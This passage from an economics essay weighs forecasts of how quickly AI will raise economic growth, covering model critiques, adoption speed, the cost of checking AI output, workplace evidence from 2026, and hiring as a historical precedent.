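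Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the Jones–Tonetti model is specific to AI. In the model, growth is slow because human labour improves slowly, but an AI agent that can do a software engineer's job is closer to an extra worker, and companies could add such workers as fast as they could pay for them. The model also treats people and machines as alternatives within each task, whereas AI may help people with the tasks that hold everything else back.

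Coey also points out that in the model, new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks. In practice, companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back, as AT&T's engineers did when they put letters on the telephone dial. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes to the model is much easier than making them.

The blogger Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts at least 30% annual growth by 2040. In the blogger's view, the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, which might happen around 2030 as robots become able to do general work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

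The logic is sound, as the last row of the earlier table shows, but the date needs much more support. The blogger relies partly on METR's time horizons and assumes that the trend carries over to physical work. METR tests computer tasks, and its best-known figures are for a 50% success rate, which would be too low to replace human electricians.

### Spreading without new factories

A mill owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors had to rearrange the mill or build a new one, but an office worker can start using an AI system within minutes on a computer the company already owns. This removes much of the delay that economic historians found with motors and telephone exchanges.

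AI still needs expensive new equipment, but its suppliers pay for most of it. According to Powell, the biggest American technology companies increased their capital spending from about $130 billion in 2023 to an estimated $730 billion in 2026, or from 8.1% to 34% of revenue. Customers therefore don't have to wait until their old equipment wears out. However, most customers share a few suppliers, who have to recover this money, so prices and the supply of computing power could still slow AI's spread.

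Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is not the same as use, because people still have to change how they work. Economists show how quickly that can happen. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* reports an analysis by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham of Yale, who found AI-assisted writing in about a quarter of the working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research received in July 2026. An economist can start using AI for writing more easily than a hospital can change how it treats patients, because the economist doesn't have to ask anyone and a clumsy sentence does little harm.

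The economist Luis Garicano makes a similar point about medicine in an interview with Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. He says that AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but clinical trials and approvals would still take years. The speed of one step is therefore weak evidence about the speed of the whole process.

### Can AI reduce the cost of checking AI?

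If AI could easily check its own work, errors would slow it down less, but the evidence from economics is mixed. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at the University of Zurich used an AI verifier to check 1,000 economics papers written by AI agents. The verifier found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. In a separate exercise, several AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers accepted by leading journals and found a grave error in one in ten. The two exercises used different methods, so they don't give a fair comparison of AI and human economists.

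Both exercises would have taken people far longer without AI. But Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found in an experiment that, in economic theory, AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw without reliably replacing the judgement needed to find it. AI also increases the number of papers to check. The *Journal of Political Economy* will raise its submission fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage poor submissions.

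Companies can also respond to expensive checking by doing less of it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code changes as output grew. This is a problem for the claim that costly errors slow adoption, because errors slow a company down only if it notices them and has to pay for them. When the harm appears years later or falls on somebody else, the company may adopt AI quickly and check too little. New York's chatbot stayed online for nearly two years after reporters exposed its wrong answers, and business owners bore the legal risk.

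### Faster research

AI could also speed up its own improvement by doing AI research. Jones and Tonetti's model includes machines that help produce ideas. But Coey notes that it has only one stock of ideas, so a better way to train AI counts the same as a better way to make cement. The model therefore can't represent AI research that makes the next round of AI research faster. Coey also suspects that AI will help scientists build on earlier work and choose better experiments, which would change parameters that the model holds fixed.

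Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this, because they expect delays in using AI even if invention speeds up. Moll and Imas (2026) are more optimistic about AI but take a similar position in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but consider economic growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

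| Forecaster | Annual economic growth |
|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, if past automation continues | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% within 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, if the whole economy resembles the computer industry | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, quoted by Moll and Imas | 10–15% |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 |

Even the 4.5% annual growth in Moll and Imas's cautious forecast would be well above the 2% at which Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation starts. At 4.5% a year, an economy nearly doubles in 15 years, while at 2% it grows by about a third. So "normal" diffusion could still bring much faster growth than the United States has had in recent decades.

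### What companies and workers show so far

The evidence from 2026 supports fast change in some activities more strongly than in the whole economy. The software company doubled its merged code changes per developer in little more than a year, while most factories took much longer to reorganise around motors. But a code change is only a step towards software that customers use. Reviewers became a bottleneck, and the study can't show that customers got twice as much value.

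Employment has changed less than output at companies like this one. Garicano told Mounk that official labour statistics showed no large falls in work for translators, customer service agents or programmers, three groups that economists expected AI to affect most. This fits slow diffusion, but it would also fit AI spreading quickly while lower prices create more demand, as happened with bank tellers for a while. We therefore can't judge how fast AI is spreading from employment alone.

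The growth in capital spending is weaker evidence still. It shows that technology companies expect high demand, but companies have been wrong about automation before, as in their forecasts for driverless cars. The spending would be evidence of lasting diffusion only if customers renewed their contracts and reorganised their work around AI.

### Hiring as a precedent

Companies have always given open-ended tasks to people, so hiring may be a better precedent for AI agents than machinery. A manager talks through vague goals with a new employee rather than writing down every step, checks samples of the work, and gradually gives the employee more freedom. A company can also take on a contractor within a week without rebuilding anything.

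This precedent doesn't necessarily mean AI will spread quickly. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs could move abroad within a decade or two. Nothing close to that share has left, even though many people abroad could do the work for lower wages. Companies often struggled to explain what they wanted, coordinate with distant staff and check the results. An agent's owner has to do the same things. If these difficulties also hold back AI, a large supply of capable, cheap agents won't be enough to make it spread quickly.

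The comparison with past automation is weakest on the supply of workers. Raising and educating a person takes about 20 years, while a developer with enough chips can start thousands of copies of an agent at once. The history of hiring is therefore a poor guide to an economy in which skilled labour can multiply quickly. Copies of one agent may also share the same mistakes, which separate employees mostly don't.

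Employers also rely on accountability and consistency that an agent lacks. A contractor who does bad work can lose future clients or face a lawsuit, whereas a company that uses an agent usually has to deal with the consequences itself, as Air Canada did. An employee who did careful work in March will probably do careful work in April, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the company using the agent then has to find out again which tasks it can do.
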